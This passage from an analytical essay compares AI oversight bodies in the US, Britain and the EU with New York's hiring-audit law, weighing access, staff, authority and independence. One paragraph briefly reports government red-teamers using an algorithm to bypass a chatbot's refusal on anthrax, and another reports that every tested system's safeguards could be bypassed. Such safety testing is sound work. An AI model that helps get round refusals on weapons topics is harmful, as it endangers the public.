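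The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements. If its budget had stayed the same throughout and all of it had gone to those evaluations, it would have had about $440,000 for each. METR used around $400,000 in computing credits on its investigation at OpenAI alone. The centre can borrow specialists from other agencies, but it could not pay for many investigations like METR's, however much access the companies gave it.

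The EU AI Office has stronger legal rights than either body and, in the spring of 2026, had about 140 staff, some 40 of them working on AI safety. If it obtained the 1,196 transcripts that METR received in its second batch, and each was a million tokens long (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. All 40 safety staff, reading full time, would need about 37 weeks to read them all.

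Oversight bodies would use AI to do much of the reading, as METR did, and would need skilled people to catch its mistakes. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. Their estimate is rough and predates AI that can do much of the reading, but it suggests the EU's AI Office could not yet make full use of the access the law allows it.

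The British institute's skill is easier to see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a team that includes former employees of OpenAI and Google. When a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for making anthrax, four of the institute's experts turned to a custom algorithm to get round the refusal. The institute could probably use more access, especially more time with each model. The American centre would probably benefit more from a larger budget than from deeper access, and the AI Office would probably benefit more from additional specialists than from deeper access.

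### Findings that bind nobody

The comptroller's auditors had the documents and the skill to read them, but they could not fine an employer. Only the city could act on the 17 possible breaches. It agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to fully investigate every possible breach, though it said it might look at some, and it declined to study why it received so few complaints.

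A government auditor can normally criticise an agency but not give it orders. This is sensible, since an official who could do both would in effect be running the agency, but it means that an agency can leave findings unused. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own AI tools, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the unfinished work included defining acceptable uses of AI. In Sweden, the social insurance inspectorate reported in 2018 that a benefits model failed on equal treatment, but the agency kept using it for years.

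Britain's institute for testing frontier models also had no power to make a company fix anything before a launch. Its first trends report, which drew on two years of tests, found that safeguards were improving but that those of every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Companies did keep working with the institute on their safeguards.

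In October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A regulator of banks or hospitals can control how its own industry uses a model, but it is badly placed to stop a developer from releasing one.

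Britain had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but the US government decided whether people in Britain could use them. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had the models before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance. A peer answered that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

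Washington's June order changed what a developer did within hours, which no published test result from either country's testing body is known to have done. The order was not necessarily good oversight, since a body with great authority and poor information can do harm quickly.

### Who hears about a finding

Some critics of AI oversight consider independence more important than access. An oversight body can impose consequences on a company or agency itself, or it can inform others who will, such as a legislature, a court, customers or the press. A body without legal powers can only inform others. If it also needs permission to publish, or reports to officials who don't want to hear bad news, it may have no effect even with full access.

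On this argument, secrecy does the most damage when an oversight body has little authority. The US testing centre, unlike a bank's regulator, cannot punish anyone. Because it has also paused its public reports and reports informally to the White House, outsiders have little reason to rely on its work. Private evaluators have a similar problem when they are not allowed to publish results about a company's internal models, as with Transluce at OpenAI.

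The British institute publishes far more, but it is also part of the government. The technology secretary at the time announced its change of name at a security conference in Munich and wrote to the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025). In July 2026 a minister said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move could get its warnings taken more seriously, but it also brings the institute closer to the people who most want AI companies to invest in Britain.

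The government has its own interests in those companies. In its October announcement, it promised the institute £120 million and also promised a separate laboratory for AI and biosecurity, supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute tests both companies' models. None of the published accounts suggests that the credits affected a finding, but a minister considering a harsh report on either company would now have slightly more to lose.

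Parliament has had some trouble reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier, and that nobody had confirmed one until that week. The delay may mean little, since Parliament is usually on holiday for much of the summer. But a committee that cannot easily question a testing body has to rely on ministers to tell it what the tests found.

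*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), which reproduces the prime minister's answers to MPs on 30 November, gives more encouraging evidence of the institute's independence. Burnham read out parts of a letter the institute had sent the day before and promised to publish it that afternoon. In the letter, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. The institute was evidently willing to tell the prime minister something uncomfortable, and the public heard about it within a day. But the prime minister still decided whether to release the letter, and its warning supported the international rules on AI that he was about to campaign for. A letter that embarrassed the government would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

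Stein and colleagues observe that the most independent auditors may be slower and less efficient than private firms, while private auditors with conflicts of interest fail to produce good audits. The hiring law tried to avoid this trade-off by letting employers choose their own "independent" auditors, and the state's auditors later listed those auditors' lack of independence among the possible breaches.

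### Does access come first?

People who put access first can fairly reply to all these cases that analysts need information to analyse and that a regulator cannot punish a breach it has never heard of. Access also builds skill over time, and Stein and colleagues advise safety institutes to learn by carrying out audits. A government might therefore do best to secure access now and hire people as the work arrives.

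Local Law 144 supports part of this reply. The state's auditors could find the 17 possible breaches only because the law had made 32 companies' bias audits public, and without publication the department would have found nothing either. Access was therefore necessary, but it was not the binding constraint, because the department already had access to the audits and needed to review them better.

The reply is stronger for the employers that posted nothing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5 percent had posted an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says researchers found audits for 14 of 267 employers, also 5 percent. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports from employers of any kind, covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

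An employer that posts no audit may still be complying with the city's rules, which cover it only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a human decision. The employer first decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot see how its recruiters use the software. Some employers may also be hiding bad results. Most of the posted audits showed acceptable ratios, and the researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes suspected that lawyers were telling clients it was safer to post nothing than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

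So the department did lack information about most employers, but it had barely tried to get it. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the law allows the department to look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, it rarely did so, and it did not follow up leads from federal discrimination cases. Its lack of access resulted largely from a lack of staff or effort, the reverse of what the reply assumes.

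Even a better-run department could not have solved one part of the problem with the posted audits. *Applied and Filtered* examined a public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, using data from each stage of its hiring process. An audit of the kind Local Law 144 requires would have compared women's share of the people registered (51.5 percent) with their share of those hired (49.8 percent) and found no significant difference. The fuller data revealed five disparities. The ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, both below the usual 0.80 threshold. Pay gaps also persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

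Even a skilled investigator could not have found those disparities from two totals. If the goal is fair hiring, access to detailed data is a limit in New York too. The city would also need more authority, because Local Law 144 does not forbid any of these disparities, and the department could not charge an employer under it for having one. Other laws do ban discrimination in hiring.

An oversight body therefore needs some access to begin, but what limits it after that depends on the task. The check of the 32 companies was limited by the quality of the review. Work on the employers that posted nothing was limited mostly by effort and staff. Checking fairness at each stage of hiring was limited by both data and the law.

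### How limits hide one another

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It relied on complaints and received hardly any. But when the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Most of the test calls did not appear in the records as complaints about hiring software.

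Suppose that 40 applicants complain in a year and the helpline loses complaints at the same rate. The department hears from ten, which doesn't seem enough to justify a specialist team, so it doesn't hire one. Without that team, nobody reviews the posted audits properly or asks why so few people complain, and the next year's figures look fine again. A manager looking at those figures would see no shortage of analysts, because the information that would show the need for them is missing.

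A shortage of staff can also hide a problem with access. The department had seldom asked employers for demonstrations of their software, so it could not know how many would refuse. The EU AI Office is in a similar position with its power to test models, which it had not announced using by early December 2026. Until it tries, nobody can tell whether its staff would struggle to use what developers hand over, or whether the staff would be ready but legal disputes could delay access for a year.

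Dependence on someone else's goodwill is also hard to notice while the goodwill lasts. The British institute had tested unreleased American models for two years before it lost some of its access in September 2026 because of a White House request. Its earlier results would not have shown that the White House could cause this.

An oversight body that doesn't know what limits it may learn more from completing one case than from surveying its needs. The department has promised to interview employers, ask them to demonstrate their tools and review the tools' documentation. If it did all of this for one employer that had posted no audit, and pursued any breach as far as a penalty, it would learn whether the employer refused to cooperate, its own staff lacked the necessary skills or the law gave it too little authority.
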